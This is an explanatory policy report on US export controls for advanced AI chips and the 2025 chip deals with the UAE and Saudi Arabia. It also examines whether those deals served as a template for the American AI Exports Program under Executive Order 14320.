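# The Gulf chip deals as a template for exporting the American AI technology stack

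## How the United States controls and promotes AI exports

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States announced agreements to supply the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia with advanced AI chips, cloud services and models. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 made it national policy to export the complete American "AI technology stack", meaning the layers a country needs to run AI: chips and data centers, data, models, security, and applications. Under the Gulf agreements, the host state provides money, land and electricity, American firms provide the chips, cloud services and models, and the US government decides whether the chips can be exported.

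The US government's authority over AI exports comes from export control law, most of which is older than the AI boom. For the Gulf, the most important detail is that Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed American permission to buy advanced chips both before and after May 2025.

### Chips, data centers and models

An advanced AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can split that work into pieces and do them at the same time. These chips are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because the design started out in computer graphics. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and the chips at the center of the Gulf agreements belong to its Blackwell generation.

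Training a large AI model takes far more than one chip. A very large model might require roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the 2022 chip that policy analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. Thirty thousand H100s working on one job over fast network links would need a little over three months. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes many chips, but they need not all be in one place.

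Orders run to tens of thousands of chips at a time. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) lists around 100,000 Blackwell chips for the first phase of Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, and 18,000 for Nvidia's first planned delivery to Saudi Arabia. The Stargate phase has a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, which is why land and electricity matter so much in these agreements.

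Few users of AI own such a chip. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, fills a data center with these chips and rents out the computing power over a network. Model developers such as OpenAI use that power to train their models and run them for customers, and other companies build applications on the models. The data center owner, cloud provider and model developer can be three different parties. Microsoft, for example, runs its cloud in data centers that an Emirati company owns.

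### Two arms of the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department restricts and promotes AI exports through separate agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the restrictions. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, traces BIS's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the president regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and directs the president to do so mainly through Commerce. BIS writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps the Commerce Control List of items that they cover.

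By contrast, the International Trade Administration (ITA) promotes exports. Its staff in Washington and American embassies help US companies find foreign customers, and they press foreign governments to buy from those companies. ITA also runs the American AI Exports Program, which Commerce set up under Executive Order 14320. By November 2026, the program's official name was the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". BIS (2026), which handles export licensing, also used the new term in a press release that month, referring to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" where it would earlier have written "AI".

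ITA can back a sale but cannot license it, so a company with a willing buyer and ITA's full support still needs BIS's approval to export its chips. BIS does not always set its own policy. The same press release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, directed and wrote the November 2026 chip rule.

### Licenses and country groups

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination and user. To see whether a sale needs one, an exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which classifies the most capable AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination country, the companies that will receive and use the item, and its intended use, any of which can trigger a license requirement.

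If a license requirement applies, the exporter checks for a license exception, a standing permission in the rules for shipments that meet certain conditions. If none fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a license. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as security measures and regular reports. The rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A resale from the UAE to a third country is a "reexport", and a handover between two companies inside the UAE is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a separate license.

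BIS sorts countries into groups for the destination check. Groups A and B mostly contain countries that get easier treatment, and group D contains countries that raise a particular concern. A country can belong to several groups.

| Group | What it marks | Effect on sales of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partners, including longstanding NATO allies, with the widest use of license exceptions | Normally no license |
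| A:6 | Partners with narrower use of those exceptions | Normally no license |
| B | A broad group with access to ordinary exceptions | None by itself |
| D:1 | National security concerns | License required |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological weapons concerns | None by itself |
| D:4 | Missile technology concerns | License required |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | License required, also for their companies' operations abroad |

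Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Groups B, D:3 and D:4. Group B made it eligible for several license exceptions, but the two D listings removed some of them. BIS gives an example in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026): an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone at an Emirati defense show if the drone fell under missile technology controls. When BIS widened its chip controls in 2023, it used existing country groups, including D:4, to define where they applied. As a result, the UAE needed a license for AI chips because it was in a group that concerned missile technology.

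License requirements apply to the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on one at a data center in a third country, unless the data center's license forbade it. BIS did not narrow this gap until November 2026.

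### The rules on Gulf purchases

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The full version of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's (2023) list of affected places, on the legal news site Mondaq, has 45 destinations, including all six Gulf monarchies.

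In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) attribute the controls on the Middle East and Central Asia partly to concern about diversion to China. Diversion is the physical transfer of controlled chips to a user or country not authorized to have them. The US government could still approve exports under the requirement. In September 2024, for instance, it approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, with limits on who could use them.

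In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. A small set of close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in a large middle tier with limits on quantity. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a company in a middle-tier country could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a license, and each country could receive up to 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Under separate limits, American cloud companies with trusted status could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

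Those numbers are small compared with the Gulf's plans. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone was to hold around 100,000 chips, each considerably more powerful than an H100. The campus could hardly have gone ahead under the country cap, and would have had to rely on whatever room American cloud companies had left under their own limits.

Commerce never enforced the caps. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13, on the eve of Trump's Gulf visit, the department published BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In it, the department instructed enforcement officials not to apply the Diffusion Rule and promised a regulation to formalize the rescission, with a replacement rule to follow later. A year later, neither regulation had appeared, and GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect,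 although Commerce was not enforcing it.

The 2023 license requirement for advanced chips remained in force. BIS later said it would keep enforcing the requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. The rule on headquarters caused enough confusion that BIS restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), on the grounds that a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule does not lapse with it. The same reasoning applies to the Gulf. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were freed from a future cap on quantities, but each sale still required a license.

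The delay that followed supports this. In October 2025, Chavez found no public sign of a license for the 18,000 chips that Nvidia planned to send to Saudi Arabia. Commerce approved the first large sales to the two countries' own AI companies in November, half a year after the announcements. It reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A few days before the rescission, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that without a general framework, chip exports would turn into country-by-country bargaining, and that the departments involved lacked the staff to do much of it well. Two customers are a small sample, but a six-month wait for prominent buyers with presidential backing suggests the worry was reasonable.

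The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026. A new BIS rule removed most of it and restored the license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies operating there. Chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need licenses too. Exports to Saudi Arabia still require licenses. The UAE's government and a list of approved companies have been exempt from the chip license requirement since July 2026, when BIS moved the country to group A:5.

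### The two Gulf buyers

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and the Emirati state effectively controls it. It owns data centers and develops AI applications. Its past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei have made American officials wary.

Humain is a Saudi AI company that launched in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain plans to work at every level from data centers to its own language models and aims to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

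### Timeline

- April 2024: Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42, together with a binding security agreement between the two companies.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 13, 2025: Commerce announces the rule's rescission and stops enforcing it; the Gulf agreements follow during Trump's visit that week.
- July 23, 2025: The White House releases the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs Executive Order 14320.
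- November 2025: Commerce approves Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country.
- March 2026: Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE go offline during the war with Iran.
- July 10, 2026: BIS moves the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5.
- November 19, 2026: BIS formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule and begins to control remote access to chips.

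## What the UAE and Saudi agreements contained

In the Gulf model, the host state provides money, land and power, American companies provide chips, cloud services and AI models, and Washington controls access to the chips. The model is a summary of separate deals between companies, some of which rest on an agreement between governments, and no single contract sets out all of it. Of four of the most prominent deals, which Chavez compared in October 2025, only Stargate UAE fits the definition completely.

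### Four arrangements

The oldest deal dates from April 2024, during the Biden administration, when Microsoft bought a minority stake in the Emirati company G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to move key parts of its own systems there. G42 owns the data centers, and Microsoft operates Azure inside them. The two companies also signed a binding security contract, negotiated with input from the US and UAE governments. The contract appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, so G42's projects on other companies' technology would fall outside it.

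The stake is a small part of Microsoft's spending in the country. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) puts the company's commitment at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of the decade. Microsoft uses its chips there to offer its own models, open-source models, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

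The Stargate UAE partners announced the project in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 funds and owns the campus, and its subsidiary Khazna builds it. Chavez expected OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms to supply and run the models, software and cloud services there. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. The project is the first gigawatt of a campus planned to reach five.

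Estimates of Stargate UAE's cost differ widely. Chavez calculated about $14.4 billion. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, projects $37.9 billion.

The number of chips is also uncertain. Chavez lists around 100,000 for the whole gigawatt, but that is probably the number for the first 200 megawatts. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates, according to The Times of Israel, that a server with 72 GB300 chips, the Blackwell model for the site, draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 servers and draw just under 200 megawatts, so the full gigawatt would probably take about half a million chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, also assumes roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

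In Saudi Arabia, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Humain announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a cluster of data center capacity for training and running large models. AWS will operate the cloud, and Humain will build and run its own language models on it. As of October 2025, the companies had not disclosed how they would split the cost or who would own the buildings. The AI Zone is in addition to a $5.3 billion ordinary AWS cloud region for Saudi Arabia. AWS was ready to open that region in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

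Humain's deal with Nvidia leaves the most to the Saudi side. Nvidia sells the chips and accompanying software, while Humain pays for, owns and operates the data centers. Nvidia announced up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000. By TrendForce's ratio, 18,000 chips draw about 35 megawatts, or 7 percent of the planned maximum. Saudi officials call the project a sovereign asset for training national models. That sovereignty covers the buildings, the models and how the chips are run, but the chips come from an American supplier.

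| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the buildings | Who runs the cloud and models | Agreement covering it, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 | Microsoft, $1.5 billion for a stake in G42 | G42 | Microsoft runs Azure; G42 runs applications on it | Company contract, with input from both governments |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms, as planned | US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership |
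| AWS–Humain | AWS and Humain, over $5 billion | Not disclosed | AWS runs the cloud; Humain runs its models | None public |
| Nvidia–Humain | Humain | Humain | Humain | None public |

### What the four deals share

All four deals put American chips in the Gulf, involve a local partner that the state owns or effectively controls, and needed US export licenses when the companies signed them. But the Gulf side pays for the whole project only at Stargate UAE and the Nvidia–Humain sites. An American company runs the cloud in every deal except Nvidia–Humain. American models are central only in the UAE, since Humain plans to run its own models in both Saudi deals. The definition of the Gulf model therefore largely describes Stargate UAE.

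Microsoft is the only American company that took a stake in its local partner, and the only one publicly known to have a binding security contract. AWS is the only one that agreed to fund a Gulf project jointly with its host.

Who runs the cloud matters most after the chips arrive, because the operator decides who gets an account and can close one. Microsoft has that power over Azure in the UAE, but Nvidia has no such role at a site that Humain runs. There, the US government depends on the conditions in its export licenses and the threat of withholding the next shipment. Chavez argues that risks become harder to identify and address the farther American firms are from a system's daily operation. But Chavez also warns that the host's sovereignty over the physical site may eventually override American influence, whatever the original plan.

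Humain has also avoided relying on Nvidia alone. By November 2025 it had a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, for 500 megawatts of computing capacity, and an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts, according to Fortune (2025). It had also partnered with Groq, a chip startup. Having several suppliers lets Humain bargain over price, but they are all American, so it remains just as dependent on the US government. Buying American chips does not guarantee that Saudi companies will use American models. Aramco, the state oil company, has spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Fortune reported.

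### The agreements between governments

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a framework for technology cooperation that the two governments presented together with the Abu Dhabi campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the partnership's public terms. G42 builds the campus and operates it with several American companies. The UAE promises strict measures against diversion, and the two governments will work together to tighten checks on who uses the computing power.

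The announcement reserves that computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large clouds. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and the two governments presented the campus as a base from which American clouds could serve much of Asia and Africa with short delays. The UAE is therefore a site for American exports to other countries as well as a buyer.

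In return for chips and other advanced technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The two sides left many of the details for later, and in October 2025 Chavez found that they had still not settled the security conditions or how to enforce them.

Saudi Arabia had no such framework when its companies signed their deals. The AWS and Nvidia projects relied on ordinary US export controls, Saudi oversight and the companies' own compliance systems. Chavez found no bilateral AI agreement in October 2025, but one was in place by November, when Commerce referred to "landmark U.S.-Saudi and U.S.-UAE AI partnership agreements". The governments' agreement therefore followed the commercial deals by about half a year.

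### The plan for 500,000 chips a year

The UAE's preliminary agreement with Washington provided for imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. Chavez, drawing on press reports, writes that 100,000 a year were expected to go to systems operated by G42 and 400,000 to American firms building in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle. Hussain (2026) writes in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* that Abu Dhabi might want to extend the arrangement to 2030. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, five full years of imports would fill the five-gigawatt campus.

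The split gives American companies daily control of four-fifths of the chips. They choose the customers, set the terms of use and answer to US authorities, much as Microsoft does with Azure. G42 would run the remaining fifth. If the American firms rent space on the campus, G42 would also own the buildings that house their chips.

The ratio limits G42 to a fifth of the country's computing power, but that is still a very large amount. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE, which hold about 100,000 chips, will equal 253,000 H100s. G42's planned share for a single year is about five times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year country cap of 50,000 H100 equivalents. After five years, G42 would have enough chips to use a gigawatt of power.

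Commerce licensed American firms first. Microsoft received new licenses in September 2025, and in early October BIS reportedly allowed Nvidia to export chips to American customers in the UAE. G42 had to wait until November. Licenses were also the obvious way to enforce the split. Since July 2026, however, approved Emirati companies have not needed a license for AI chips, so Washington can no longer use licensing to hold G42 to its one-fifth share.

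### The investment pledges

The UAE's main pledge is a framework for investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to Hussain, it covers semiconductors, AI infrastructure and data centers, among other things. The two countries agreed on it in March 2025, two months before the chip deal. A White House fact sheet that Hussain cites described the money as "previously committed" when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May. The chip deal therefore cannot have produced the $1.4 trillion pledge, although it may have given the UAE a stronger reason to pay.

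The pledge averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Emirati funds already invest heavily in the United States and might have invested some of this money there anyway.

The link between chips and investment is clearer for data centers. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) described the partnership as including "dual investments". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* explains that Emirati companies and funds buy American chips for use in the region and join American partners in financing computing and energy projects in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 co-founded, planned to invest about $7 billion in Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Hussain.

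In practice, the US government treated these pledges as a condition. Just Security noted that Commerce reportedly approved G42's chips only after pressing the UAE to deliver on them. The pledges are separate from the stake that the UAE's national security adviser bought in a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

Saudi Arabia's promises are less closely tied to chips than the UAE's. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* places Humain's data centers within $600 billion of commitments between Saudi Arabia and the United States, which extend well beyond AI. But Humain later adopted something like the UAE's two-way arrangement. Its original plan from May covered only Saudi Arabia, but in November 2025 it announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000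 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

### Chips announced, licensed and delivered

The chips had not begun to move by July 2025, two months after Trump's visit. Al Otaiba said that month that teams from both countries were working "to get chips moving" (Combs, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*).

The first large approvals for the Gulf companies themselves came on November 19, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows "both companies", G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The wording is unclear about whether each company gets 35,000 or they share them, but the total is most likely 70,000. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 for each company, and the power figures support this. Just Security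 describes the approvals as enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. By TrendForce's ratio, 35,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, while half that number would draw only 35 megawatts.

Microsoft's licenses are harder to compare because the company counts in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that Biden-era licenses had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. The September 2025 licenses added the equivalent of 60,400 more, including GB300s. A GB300 is perhaps eight times as fast as an A100 for AI training, so the new licenses cover the equivalent of about 7,500 GB300s, far fewer than G42's 35,000.

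| Buyer | Announced or requested | Licensed | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Part of the 400,000 a year for American firms | 21,500 A100 equivalents under Biden; 60,400 more in September 2025 | The 21,500, by November 2025 |
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no license needed since July 2026 | A "first batch" by May 2026, number not public |
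| Humain | 18,000 at first; later up to 600,000 over three years, partly in the US | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025, number not public |

Deliveries are far below plans in both countries. G42's license covered about a third of the chips it had sought for a single year, and about a third of what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold. In May 2026, Al Otaiba said in a speech on the UAE Embassy's website that the first batch had arrived and more chips were on the way. According to Just Security, G42 had received only that batch when the rules changed in July. American partners can bring in chips under their own licenses, so G42's deliveries do not show how many chips the campus will have. Humain's license covers nearly twice its first order from Nvidia, but only about 6 percent of its later 600,000-chip plan.

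### The sites at the end of 2026

The first part of Stargate UAE has kept close to its schedule. In October 2025, G42 promised 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A month later, Epoch AI found two buildings partly finished and no clear sign of work on others. Khazna had completed both buildings by early December 2026, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were entering commissioning, when a data center is tested before it goes into service, and that crews were preparing for the next phase. The two buildings account for 4 percent of the five gigawatts planned for the campus.

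The four gigawatts planned after Stargate UAE may differ considerably from the 2025 design. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plans because of the war with Iran. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Two people, one of them an industry executive, expected the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, but that it was continuously reviewing the project's specifics. A network would give the American partners more sites to supply and supervise, though the division of roles could stay the same.

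Humain is further from its targets. In August 2025, it announced plans to open 100-megawatt sites in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026. By March, both were still under construction and the target had moved to the second quarter, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion.

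Humain now runs a cloud on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. Humain reports that customers use more than 90 percent of the system's capacity. That suggests demand, but the figure doesn't show how large the cloud is, and a small system fills up easily.

Larger projects are at an early stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is part of Neom, the kingdom's new development region. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius is the first customer for Humain's campus there.

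In October 2026, Humain also announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives a target of June 2027 for those 50 megawatts, which still depend on final agreements. If the deal goes through, an American company will use about 60 percent of the new capacity. That would bring Humain closer to the UAE's arrangement, in which most of the computing power serves American firms, although Humain would still own the site.

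Humain also signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund in November 2026 to pay for its expansion. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million will buy chips for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million will pay for grid connections that could support one gigawatt, about 40 times as much. Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors as well, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). If it succeeds, private and foreign investors will provide part of the funding that the Gulf model assigns to the host state.

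## In what sense the Gulf agreements were a template for the July 2025 policy

Calling the Gulf agreements a template for the July 2025 export policy can mean that they caused the policy, that officials held them up as the example to follow, or that the policy copied their terms. The evidence is strongest for the second meaning. Officials often presented the deals as an early success of their export strategy, though they apparently never explicitly called them the template for the new program. The policy copied few of the deals' terms, and there is little sign that the deals caused it, because most of its parts have older origins.

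### The Action Plan and the executive order

The AI Action Plan is a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. Near the end, in a part on international diplomacy and security, it recommends that the United States export its full technology stack "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The stated reason is that countries that cannot get American AI will turn to America's rivals.

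The plan recommends only one action under that heading. The Commerce Department should collect proposals for full-stack packages from groups of companies and select some of them, and the State Department and the government's trade and development finance agencies should then help close the deals. The deals would have to meet security requirements that the US government approves. Other passages in the same part of the plan concern tighter controls, including using chips' location features to check that the chips are not in countries of concern, and using tariffs against partners that supply US adversaries with what Washington withholds from them.

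Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed the same day, turned the recommendation into instructions. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), has two stated aims: to extend American leadership in AI, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Commerce also had to invite proposals from industry, and each proposal had to:

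- cover all five layers of the stack;
- identify target countries or regions;
- explain who would build, own and operate the data centers;
- list the federal support that the companies wanted;
- comply with export controls.

Commerce picks the winning proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Each becomes a "priority AI export package", which mainly means better access to government finance. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies under the Secretary of State, coordinates that finance. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can buy shares in a project, lend alongside private banks and insure against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical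 assistance. The order provided no new money for this.

The Secretary of State also has to write a single government strategy for AI exports, look for foreign rules that put American sellers at a disadvantage, and coordinate partnerships with particular countries.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not appear in the order, in the plan's international part, or in the order's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Their absence from the order proves little, since the order names no foreign country as a customer. But any case for a template has to rest on similar terms or on what officials said elsewhere.

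### Which terms carried over

Some of the language did carry over from the Gulf deals to the July order. Two months before the order, in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of May 15, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the UAE agreement as extending "the world's leading American tech stack" to a strategic partner.

The terms themselves have less in common. The official summary of the UAE agreement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It covers the Abu Dhabi data centers, American security standards, easier Emirati investment in the United States, and a working group to monitor progress. Officials described other terms in interviews and testimony.

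| | UAE agreement, May 2025 | Executive Order 14320, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a deal | The two governments | Groups of companies, by answering a public call |
| What the buyer gets | Mainly chips, data centers and cloud services | A package with all five layers |
| Who pays | Mainly the UAE side for the campus | Left to each proposal, with US public finance available |
| Investment in the United States in return | An equal amount | No requirement |
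| Who operates the data centers | Mostly American companies | Any company, but the proposal must identify it |
| Security | Measures against diversion and checks on customers | Compliance with export controls, plus security measures for the AI models and systems |

The strongest evidence that the July 2025 order did not copy the Gulf deals is that it has no investment requirement, so a country that buys a package does not have to invest anything in the United States. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called matching investment probably the "number one headline" of the UAE deal in an interview on May 19, 2025, which Zero Hedge's *David Sacks' Lieutenant Explains The Real Reason* partly transcribes. He said that for every megawatt of data center capacity the UAE built at home, it would pay for a megawatt in the United States. Lutnick told the Senate that the match was in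 chips, while a Bloomberg report, The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), put it in dollars. Officials described the unit differently, but they all treated the match as central. Lutnick also tied it to keeping more than half of AI computing power on American soil.

The order also differs from the Gulf deals in its use of public money. The Gulf states could pay for their own data centers and did not need American loans. The order's main benefit is financing, which matters most to buyers that, unlike the UAE, are short of money.

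The requirement for American operators came closest to becoming general policy. At a June 4, 2025 hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick about the UAE deal. Lutnick described its terms and then said that all allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud. That would have made a central term of the UAE agreement a worldwide condition. But the order issued seven weeks later required companies only to explain who would operate the data centers. Lutnick's rule also did not fit all the Gulf deals, since Humain planned to run its Nvidia data centers itself.

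The policy's drafters may have learned from the Gulf deals to ask who builds, owns and operates a data center, because the deals differ so much on those points. But anyone planning a data center would ask this, so it is weak evidence that the deals influenced the policy.

The order also left unclear what "the stack" meant. Dean Ball, who identifies himself as the order's primary staff author, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that there was much confusion about the term inside and outside government. Commerce asked the public whether the definition needed clarifying. If officials had been using the Gulf deals as a template, they could have pointed to them to explain the term.

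The program moved closer to the Gulf deals in April 2026, when Commerce published detailed rules that allow a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company, to be the main hardware supplier or the model supplier in a package for its own country. Chavez argued that month, in Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, that this provision in effect codifies the G42 and Humain arrangements, with some limits. That reading is reasonable, and the provision is probably the best example of a Gulf feature in the program. But it came more than eight months after the order, which has no such provision. The order does leave room for more agreements like the UAE's, because it requires the Secretary of State to coordinate partnerships with particular countries.

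### What officials said about the deals

In the same essay, Chavez wrote that the US government has "basically called" the Saudi and UAE deals models for the export program. Chavez did not cite a statement, and no official appears to have said quite that in public, though several came fairly close.

The closest statement to calling the deals a template comes from Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, who had traveled to the Gulf with Trump. Asked about the Middle East at a Senate hearing on September 10, 2025, seven weeks after the order, he called the Saudi and UAE deals "the first big ones we've done" and an example of how seriously the administration took technology exports (Senate Commerce Committee, *U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell Q&A at Subcommittee Hearing*, 2025).

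This places the deals within the export policy as its first major cases, but it does not make them the pattern for later ones. The export program Kratsios described was a more flexible, modular package into which companies from allied countries could fit their own technology.

In his interview, which came before the order, Krishnan called the UAE agreement the "first AI acceleration partnership", which suggests that the White House expected more, and described it as a way to get wealthy allies to adopt the American AI stack. In TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), the deal is "described as a template for similar partnerships to follow". However, the word "template" is not in Zero Hedge's partial transcript and may be the summarizer's. Even if Krishnan used it, "similar partnerships" would most naturally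 mean more agreements between governments, whereas the order created a program for companies.

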